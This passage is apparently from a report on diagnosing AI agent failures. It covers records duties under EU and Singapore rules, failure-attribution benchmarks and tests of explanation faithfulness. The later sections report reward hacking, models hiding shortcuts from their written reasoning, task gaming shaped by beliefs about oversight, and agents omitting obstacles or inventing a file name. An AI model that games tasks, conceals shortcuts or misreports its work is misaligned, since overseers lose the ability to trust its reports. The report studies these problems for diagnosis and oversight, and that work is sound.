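Samples of this size can show that a problem exists, but they easily miss others. If one developer in ten had a particular need, a random sample of eight would miss it 43% of the time, and a random sample of twelve 28% of the time. These samples were not random. To fill the gap, researchers would have to interview finance managers, claims handlers and auditors about failures in their own processes, rather than more developers.

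### Five people asking about one failure

The double payment left nobody outside the company worse off, so a different example is more useful. Suppose a phone company's agent refuses a customer a contract because its credit search returned the record of someone else with the same name. The table gives hypothetical answers that the company might reasonably accept from its staff or offer to others.

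| Who asks | Question | Evidence needed | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Which step went wrong, and is it still going wrong? | Full trace of the run, including the search result; recent changes to the agent and its tools | "Since an update on 2 March, the credit search has matched on name alone. We have reversed the update." |
| Process owner, here the head of sales | Who else did this affect, and can the agent keep working? | A search across all runs since the update; the final decision in each | "It affected 41 other applicants. Staff will approve every refusal until we have rechecked them." |
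| Auditor | Which control should have caught this, and did it work? | The policy in force at the time; approval records; proof that nobody has altered them | "A person should review each refusal. Twelve of the 42 have no recorded review." |
| Affected customer | Why did you refuse me, and what can I do about it? | The personal data used and its effect on the decision; the result with correct data | "We used another person's missed payments by mistake. With your own record, we would have accepted you." |
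| Executive | How serious is this, and should we keep using agents here? | Number of cases and their cost; confidence in the diagnosis; other systems with the same fault | "It affected 42 people. We have confirmed the cause by testing. One other agent uses this search, and we have paused it." |

The interviews directly support only the engineer's questions. The other questions are based on what each person has to decide, and the customer's questions also reflect European law. Researchers have not yet established how well these answers would satisfy process owners or executives.

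An engineer can often answer the first question from a single trace, but the head of sales needs to search thousands of runs for the same fault. A tool that displays single runs well may not help with that search. The auditor also has to look at runs that ended well, because a missing review is a control failure even if the agent made the right decision.

The customer shouldn't receive the trace, because it contains another person's credit record. A short explanation is more useful, though it still has to be faithful. "You did not meet our credit criteria" might accurately describe the agent's conclusion, but it would hide the mistake from the person best placed to notice it.

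Executives usually depend on what other people tell them. If an engineer has found the cause of a failure but explains it in terms the executive can't follow, the executive may conclude that nobody knows what happened. Conversely, a confident but wrong explanation can reassure everyone. Any study of how explanations affect organisational confidence therefore needs to establish what leaders heard, as well as whether the engineers had solved the problem.

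### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A phone company that builds and uses its own credit agent is both. Four articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, concern records and explanations.

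| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Record or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Record |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Record |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Record |
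| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain to a person seriously affected by a decision what role the system played and the main elements of the decision | Reason |

The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, as would most agents that handle orders or maintain software. For much of the work companies give to agents, the Act therefore requires neither these logs nor an explanation under Article 86.

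Even for high-risk systems, the duty to log doesn't guarantee that a company can explain a decision. Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields they must contain. A log of times, tool names and outcomes might be enough to comply, but it would not show that the phone company had used the wrong person's credit record.

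The retention period could also be too short. The Act normally allows a company to delete logs after six months, so a customer who discovers the mistake eight months later may find them gone. The Act also only requires a deployer to keep logs "under its control", and a deployer whose agent runs on a supplier's servers may have few of these.

The EU postponed most of these duties shortly before the first of them were due to apply. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

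It is less clear whether the right to an explanation has also been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the postponement as covering the provisions that set the legal framework for high-risk systems. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the chapter on those systems, but Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a separate chapter on enforcement. A company that uses AI to assess credit would be unwise to assume it has until December 2027 to prepare explanations.

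### The European ruling on credit decisions

Customers may already have a right to a reason for an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. When the customer sought to enforce that decision, the enforcing court asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

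According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

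A company asked for the reason behind an agent's decision can hardly give one without a record of how the agent made it. If the agent relied on a credit search, the company needs to know what the search returned at the time. If it returned someone else's credit record, the company could test whether the customer's own record would have changed the result by replaying the decision live several times with each record.

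Trade secrets do not automatically exempt a company from giving an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal them must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This could matter when the explanation depends on a supplier's model or software. The law may change, because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these as still under negotiation.

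### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes AI agents. The guidelines would therefore cover an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, although that agent would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk category.

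The draft guidelines that MAS published in November 2025 include both auditability and explainability among their expectations, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the draft, the explainability required depends on the risk of the system, how heavily the institution relies on it and how it affects customers. A bank would therefore need to give a fuller explanation for an agent that refuses loans than for one that sorts internal email.

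The expectations on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of a system follow a year later. According to Tan, MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, so the executive's questions in the table are also partly a matter of supervision. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that institutions answer for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, so banks have another reason to secure access to their suppliers' records. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

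## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure

Researchers study failure attribution, the task of identifying which component and step caused a failed run. They collect failed runs, ask experts to label where each one went wrong, and measure how often an investigator picks the same place. The investigator is usually a language model that reads the log, so researchers can change the records while keeping the failures the same. A few experiments test people instead.

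### The decisive step

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so researchers need a rule for choosing between them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the later steps adjust. If τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

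Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest *t* is the decisive step.

Annotators have to imagine how the run would have gone if a mistake had been corrected. If they imagine every later step going well, correcting even a harmless early slip would seem to prevent the failure. They therefore have to judge which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues accept that this can be subjective.

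In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. An early mistake doesn't count if a later component is responsible for catching it, because the run is still recoverable. If that component misses the mistake, its step becomes the decisive one.

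Suppose the manufacturer divides its invoice work among three agents. At step 3, a search agent reads 50 of the 63 payments to a supplier and reports that an invoice is unpaid. At step 5, a checking agent, which is supposed to compare the number of rows with the total, approves the report. At step 6, a payment agent pays the supplier a second time. The search agent at step 3 is the cause under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, while the checking agent at step 5 is the cause under TraceElephant's rule. The manufacturer would want to fix both. An investigator who answers "step 3" would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

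Neither rule identifies the kind of failure that occurred. Researchers classify failures with taxonomies such as MAST (Cemri et al., 2025), which covers failures of design, coordination and verification. In the invoice example, a search tool that returns only 50 rows is a design failure. A search agent that doesn't pass on the total is a coordination failure, and a checker that approves without comparing the numbers is a verification failure. The design failure is the hardest to express as a decisive step, because someone chose the row limit long before the run began.

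### The first benchmark, Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failure logs. The logs came from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Software had assembled 126 of these systems. Microsoft researchers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs were much longer. The logs contain what the agents wrote but generally not the inputs they received, so they are close to output-only logs.

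Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log. This is one of the few measurements of how long people take to diagnose agent failures, but it isn't a typical diagnosis time for a company. The total probably includes time the experts spent discussing doubtful cases and checking each other's labels. They also had each log in front of them and knew from the start that the run had failed.

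The annotators spent some of their time recovering information that the logs lacked. When an agent had browsed the web without finding an answer, they had to visit the same websites to see whether the sites lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Even then, they marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled these by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the mistake in each log. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was the best method for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step was best for naming the decisive step, with 14.2%. Averaged the same way, picking a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time.

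Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the longer Who&When logs involve 5.7 agents on average. On these logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. A developer who learns only that the web-browsing agent was responsible may still have dozens of steps to read.

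Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the decisive step. They did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A method that a company couldn't trust to explain a particular failure might therefore still help it decide which agent to improve first.

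### What inputs and configuration add

TraceElephant tests most directly whether better records help people find the cause of a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran three agent systems 380 times on research questions and software repairs, and kept the 220 runs that failed. Their software sat between the agents and the language model and copied every request and reply. The traces contain each step's inputs and tool results, and metadata on the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

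They then removed parts of the record and asked an investigator to find the cause of the same failures. The results below are for a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps as it worked.

| Record given to the investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

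The headline 76% improvement in step accuracy with full traces is a relative gain, from 0.17 to 0.30. The investigator found the right step in 13 more failures out of every 100, but still missed it in 70. Accuracy in naming the agent rose by 22%, also in relative terms.

Inputs were more useful than metadata for finding the step that caused the failure. This fits the double payment example, where only the inputs showed that the model had never been given a record of the earlier payment.

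The experiment is good evidence that fuller records make diagnosis more accurate, because the failures and the investigator stayed the same. When the investigator read the whole trace at once, its step accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.28 to 0.16. However, the annotators chose their labels using full traces, which may favour an investigator that sees the same information. The experiment also tested a language model, so it doesn't measure how much time fuller records would save an engineer.

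Another limit is that every failure in the benchmark has an agreed cause. The annotators discussed doubtful cases until they reached a consensus, so no failure could be recorded as unexplained. Before these discussions, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts disagreed quite often even with full traces, which suggests that some failures have more than one reasonable explanation.

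Chen, Wang and colleagues also re-examined the Who&When logs. They estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures, or about 39 of the 184, from outputs alone. These would be opaque failures for a team with only the outputs. In one example, the researchers reran the original system to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

Replay improved accuracy less than fuller records did. The investigator proposed up to three possible causes, and the software reran the system to each suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, meaning the correct step was identified in about seven more of the 220 failures. Agent accuracy barely changed.

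The researchers didn't run the corrected tasks to the end because many of the systems had deeper design problems and might have failed anyway. This complicates any definition that relies on a single correction making the run succeed, since correcting one step may have no visible effect if a system has several independent faults.

### How far causes lie from symptoms

Engineers often work backwards from the last thing that went wrong. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far back engineers might have to go. They used the banking tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. Each task has a list of required actions, so the researchers could find the first one the agent missed or got wrong.

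Of 83 failed banking runs, 78 involved a wrong or missing action. The first such action came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and in one case 26. It preceded the final failure in 62 of the 78 runs (79%). On average, 3.2 further violations followed the first.

In one of these tasks, a customer wants to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails and the account can't be closed. When the agent tries to correct itself, it wrongly blames the account information and repeats the faulty call. Someone who looked only at the last error would start with the refusal to close the account, although the problem was the amount missing from the earlier deposit request.

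Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a very different pattern in other parts of τ-bench. They replayed 596 failed airline and retail runs to find the step that made success impossible, and only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. The convention is to label such a failure at the point where the agent stopped, which is at or near the end of the run.

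Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. If an agent never makes a required deposit, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues count the missing deposit as the first violation, even if the conversation continues for another ten steps. Naagarajan and Streif find no decisive step, because the agent could have made the deposit at any time before it stopped. The two teams also used different models and tasks. A finding that the cause was four steps back therefore depends on the definition, models and tasks used.

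Labelling conventions can also make an investigator look better than it is. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time. When replay can confirm a failure's decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. By that standard, the methods they tested had no advantage on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

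### Planted faults and natural failures

The highest scores come from tests on faults that researchers planted. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that connects the steps of a run in a causal graph. The graph links each step to the same agent's next step, to steps where other agents receive its messages, and to later steps that use its data. The system then works backwards from the error and ranks the possible causes, without using a language model. On 550 synthetic failures, it ranked the true cause first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, and took 0.12 seconds per run.

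AgentTrace relies heavily on where a step falls in the run. Position alone, without the content of the steps or the links between them, gave the right answer 87.3% of the time. Wang had placed 60% of the faults in step 2 or 3 of runs that were only 8 to 15 steps long, so a system that learned to favour early steps would do well. Each run also had exactly one fault, and Wang had checked its effect.

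Wang argues that position matters because early planning decisions shape everything that follows, not only because of the benchmark. TraceElephant partly supports this, since decisive steps were concentrated early in the runs of two of its systems but spread throughout the runs of the third. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, the labels were mostly at the end. A rule about position that works for one system could therefore mislead engineers working on another.

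*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods and models on natural and planted failures, which allows a closer comparison. When the model GLM-5.2 read each log in one go, it found the right step in 17.9% of the natural failures in Who&When and in 69.7% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a later dataset with planted errors. Part of this gap may come from differences in the tasks and systems, and Who&When Pro sometimes accepts more than one answer. Still, a company that tests a diagnostic tool only on faults its engineers planted should expect worse results on real failures.

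### Accuracy with newer models

Automated diagnosis improved considerably between 2025 and late 2026. Deng, Zheng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, correctly identified the decisive step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When failures and the responsible agent in 72.3%, more than any of the seven other methods they tested. DeFA maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces the causes and effects of their errors, and uses a language model to choose the decisive step.

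In one Who&When failure, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A browsing agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA connected these steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Someone who saw only the final answer couldn't tell whether the agents had found the wrong table or misread the right one.

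Better models account for some of the improvement. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the decisive step without a specialised method. The models were right on 43% to 52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and 25% to 39% of long logs, which average 29. The percentages imply that the study used only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a score by almost four points. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may be out of date.

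Zheng, Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of smaller models to predict which step had failed. This was usually more accurate than asking the model. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, though, because it was trained on labelled failures and may have learned where in a log the labelled step usually is.

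Training a specialised model can help too. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that found the step that caused the failure in 63.3% of cases on the TracerTraj dataset, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model. A company with poor records would lack the large collection of failures with known causes needed to train such a model.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem to be harder to diagnose. For *CUADebug* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues collected 204 natural failures of such agents. On the main set of 144, their best automated investigators found the right step 29.2% of the time when given screenshots from before and after each action. The best score for identifying both the step and the detailed type of error was 19.4%. This may matter for payment agents that work through suppliers' websites, although the investigators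 tested were older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Failures | Investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 natural failures | DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, about 63 short logs | Best of five commercial models (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, about 28 long logs | Best of the same five models | 82.1% | 39.3% |
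| Who&When Pro, 300 runs with planted errors | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon (Jiang and colleagues) | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Computer-use agents, 144 natural failures | Best version of CUADebug (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) | Not applicable | 29.2% |

A diagnosis that misses the exact step can still be useful if it is close. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of the Who&When failures. That would save an engineer a lot of reading in a 100-step run, but in a nine-step run, three steps either way covers most of the log.

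### Whether a diagnosis helps with the repair

Companies usually want a diagnosis so that they can fix the problem, and three of these studies tested whether a diagnosis helps them do so. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable skills for agents. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

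The other two teams had agents retry the tasks they had failed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three more attempts at each failed banking task. Retrying alone fixed 22 of the 83 failures. Telling the agent how its previous attempt had been assessed fixed 17. An automated diagnosis with advice for the next attempt fixed 39, and monitoring the agent during the new attempt raised this to 49.

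On the simpler retail tasks, a plain retry fixed 23 of 26 failures and a diagnosis with advice fixed 24, so diagnosis had little room to improve the result. Banking tasks have stricter rules and more actions that change records, which makes them more like a company's core processes. But a company can't retry a payment as freely as a researcher can retry a simulation, because the failed run may already have moved the money.

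The automated diagnosis was useful even though it was not very precise. The step it ranked as most suspicious was a median of 5.5 steps from the first violation, barely better than the 6.0 steps from simply picking the most recent step. But the wider region it marked as suspicious included the first violation in 72% of cases, and the language model that wrote the advice could use that whole region.

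Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found something similar with computer-use agents. When an agent resumed a failed task from just before the expert-labelled cause, with only the history of the earlier attempt, it succeeded 13.9% of the time. An automated diagnosis raised this to 28.5%, and a human expert's diagnosis raised it to 31.9%. The instructions differed in format and the automated version chose its own restarting point, so the results don't isolate the effect of the diagnoses. But the small gap between the automated and expert results suggests that roughly the right correction is often enough.

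About two-thirds of the runs failed again even with the expert's diagnosis. The agent may have ignored the advice or made a new mistake. Finding the cause of one failure therefore doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed, and a leader who expects success could lose confidence even after a correct diagnosis.

### Tests with developers

Two of the research teams that interviewed practitioners about their needs also built tools and tested them with users. Sheng and colleagues asked 12 developers, most of them researchers, to investigate failed runs of Magentic-One. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one failure with DiLLS, which summarises a run at three levels of detail, and 20 minutes on another with a chronological log.

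Developers reported an average of 3.67 problems when they used DiLLS and 2.25 when they used the log. They also agreed more with DiLLS, where 58% of the problems were found by all three people who examined the case, compared with 20% with the log. Their confidence in their findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

The study had no list of correct answers, so nobody knows how many of the reported problems had caused the failure. DiLLS could have directed everyone to the same misleading detail, which would have increased agreement and confidence. The improvement may also come partly from the agents' accounts of their progress, which DiLLS adds to the log, rather than from better organisation alone.

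Wang, Koh and colleagues tested XAgen with eight people from the multinational where they had done their interviews. XAgen draws a run as a flowchart and uses a language model to judge the result of each task. Participants tried to improve two faulty sets of agents, one for designing a web page and the other for summarising academic research. They used XAgen for one set and raw logs with a commercial monitoring dashboard for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, but the study didn't measure whether they found the right causes. Some copied the language model's criticisms into the agents' instructions, and one participant considered the criticisms "sometimes even more thorough than my own".

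None of these studies compared how long people took to find the same cause with better and worse records. Sheng and colleagues fixed the time and counted problems, while Wang, Koh and colleagues left timing to future work. The hours that the Who&When annotators spent are known, but no comparison group had fuller traces. So the experiments support the claim that poor records make diagnosis less accurate, but they don't directly test whether poor records also make it slower. A fairly simple test would give engineers the same failures with either full traces or output-only logs, and record how long each engineer takes to find the right cause.

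### Applying the results in a company

The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that an investigator needs the inputs to each step as well as the outputs. The size of the benefit will vary, and a company whose agents mostly fail because of a broken tool might gain more from recording tool results than the average gain reported in TraceElephant.

Companies may also find failures easier to diagnose than in these benchmarks, because most production agents in the survey described earlier took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Those runs are close in length to the short Who&When logs, on which current methods do best. If a company lets its agents work longer without approval, failures will probably become harder to attribute, so it will need better records at the same time.

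Most of the TraceElephant tests provided the correct answer to the task, which real investigators may not have. Without it, step accuracy with full traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The right outcome is obvious for a double payment once the supplier complains, but in a disputed insurance claim, people may disagree about whether the agent failed at all.

The actual cause may also be missing from the options the investigator can choose from. Who&When attributes a failure to the agent that made the decisive mistake, so an investigator using it on the double payment would have to select one of the agent's steps. It would be more useful to report that someone set the search tool to return 50 rows and that the payment system accepted the same invoice twice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues include a category for faults in tools and the surrounding system, and a company's own list of causes should include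 one too.

A company could test an automated investigator before relying on it, using past failures that its engineers have already explained, and compare it with simple rules such as "always name the last step". If the investigator is no more accurate than those rules, its explanations are no better than guesses and cost more to produce. If it is more accurate, engineers could use it to decide where to read first, then check its answer by replaying the suspect step live.

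## Tests of whether agents' explanations are true

An investigator who finds the step where a run went wrong may still not know why the model took it. In the double payment, the model had a list of 50 payments and a note that there were 63, and it paid anyway. An engineer can read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or ask the model to explain its action afterwards. With access to the model itself, the engineer can also measure its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. All three methods can produce a plausible explanation that is wrong.

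### Changing the input to test an explanation

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's behaviour to check an explanation against it, so they test predictions that follow from the explanation. If an agent says it rejected an invoice because the delivery address was wrong, it should usually accept the invoice when they correct the address and repeat the step. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show the behaviour with the original input, and *p′* the share after one factor has changed. If *p* − *p′* is large, the factor mattered and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the difference is close to zero, the explanation shouldn't give that factor as the reason.

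In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. An investigation like this costs about $1–2 in model fees.

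Thirty attempts are enough to detect only large effects. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 25 percentage points between two sets of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted a factor as important only if changing it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as unimportant if the rate moved by 15 points or less.

The test can also miss a real cause. If an agent rejects an invoice both because the address is wrong and because the supplier is blocked, correcting the address won't change the decision. An edit may also change more than the engineer intended. For example, deleting a paragraph to remove one instruction shortens the prompt and may remove useful context. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several things at once, but still treated only the measured results as reliable, not the explanations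 their system wrote.

Changing the input can also help separate possible motives. *Why do models task game* examined models that appear to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended on what it had been led to believe about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit would probably not change with those beliefs.

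### What written reasoning leaves out

Early tests added hints to questions and checked whether models' explanations mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often followed a hint, such as a suggested answer, but gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025 Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

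*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also separates a model's reasoning from its visible answer, because earlier work on 12 open-weight models found that the two differ in how often they acknowledge a hint. A company that saves only its agent's final message could therefore lose an acknowledgement that appears only in the reasoning.

Another kind of test edits the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer reflects the inserted mistake, the model was using its written reasoning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 models on maths problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, while larger models lost much less.

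Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured robustness, and their result for larger models is ambiguous as a test of faithfulness. A large model may have detected and corrected the error, which would mean it was processing its own reasoning closely, or it may have reached the answer without relying on the text at all.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Excluding the final statement of what the answer was based on, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. Two discussions of the same question will share a lot of wording whatever they conclude, and one model had only three reversals to compare. Still, an engineer comparing a successful run with a failed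 one may find nearly identical reasoning and learn little from it.

Most of these results come from older or smaller models, and evidence from newer ones suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less likely to spot a problem in it. OpenAI attributes little or none of this decline to a new technique called recurrent depth, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts this.

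Monitorability is slightly different from faithfulness. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. For example, a model might explain that it paid an invoice because "the supplier, amount and order number match". That reason could be true and relevant, but a reader would still not learn that the model had seen only 50 of 63 payments.

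### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can make the problem worse. Models in training sometimes earn good scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

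In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from only two runs. Neither figure describes Gemini 4 Argon as customers use it, because the run was not part of any production model. Google had applied the penalty to the reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

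At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it remained worthwhile, but finding no mention of a shortcut had become less reassuring. Suppose 10% of runs involve a shortcut and the reasoning never mentions one that didn't happen. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one is 1.2% with the first figure and 3.9% with the second.

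A company that trains its own agent could cause the same problem. If the manufacturer penalised every run in which the invoice agent admitted to skipping a check, the agent might still skip checks but stop admitting it. It would be safer to score the agent's actions, such as whether it retrieved all 63 payments, and not its reasoning.

### Accounts given after the event

A model asked to explain a past action generates its explanation from the text in its context, usually the record of the run. The explanation may be no better than a guess by anyone else who reads that record. If an engineer asks a newer version of the model, the explanation comes from a model that didn't take the action.

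Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can do better. They showed a model its own earlier response and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have altered it. In the randomNum case, the question was whether renaming the inputs would have changed the stated range. The researchers knew the answer because they had made the change. Training on such questions made models substantially better at answering them, even for prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. An engineer may therefore learn more by asking an agent "Would you have paid if the list had included this payment?" than by asking "Why did you pay?" If there is a saved copy of the run, it is better still to make the change and rerun the agent.

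An agent's account of its work can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's behaviour can improve while its reporting of difficulties gets worse. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

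Instructions can also cause omissions. In another case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name for a tool call when the file it needed was missing. The cause was an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without it, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Companies often impose strict formats on agents so that other software can read the output, and a format with no field for reporting problems may have the same effect. Such a field is easy to add, and it resembles the option to answer "cannot be determined", which reduced wrong answers in the tests of silent tool failures described earlier.

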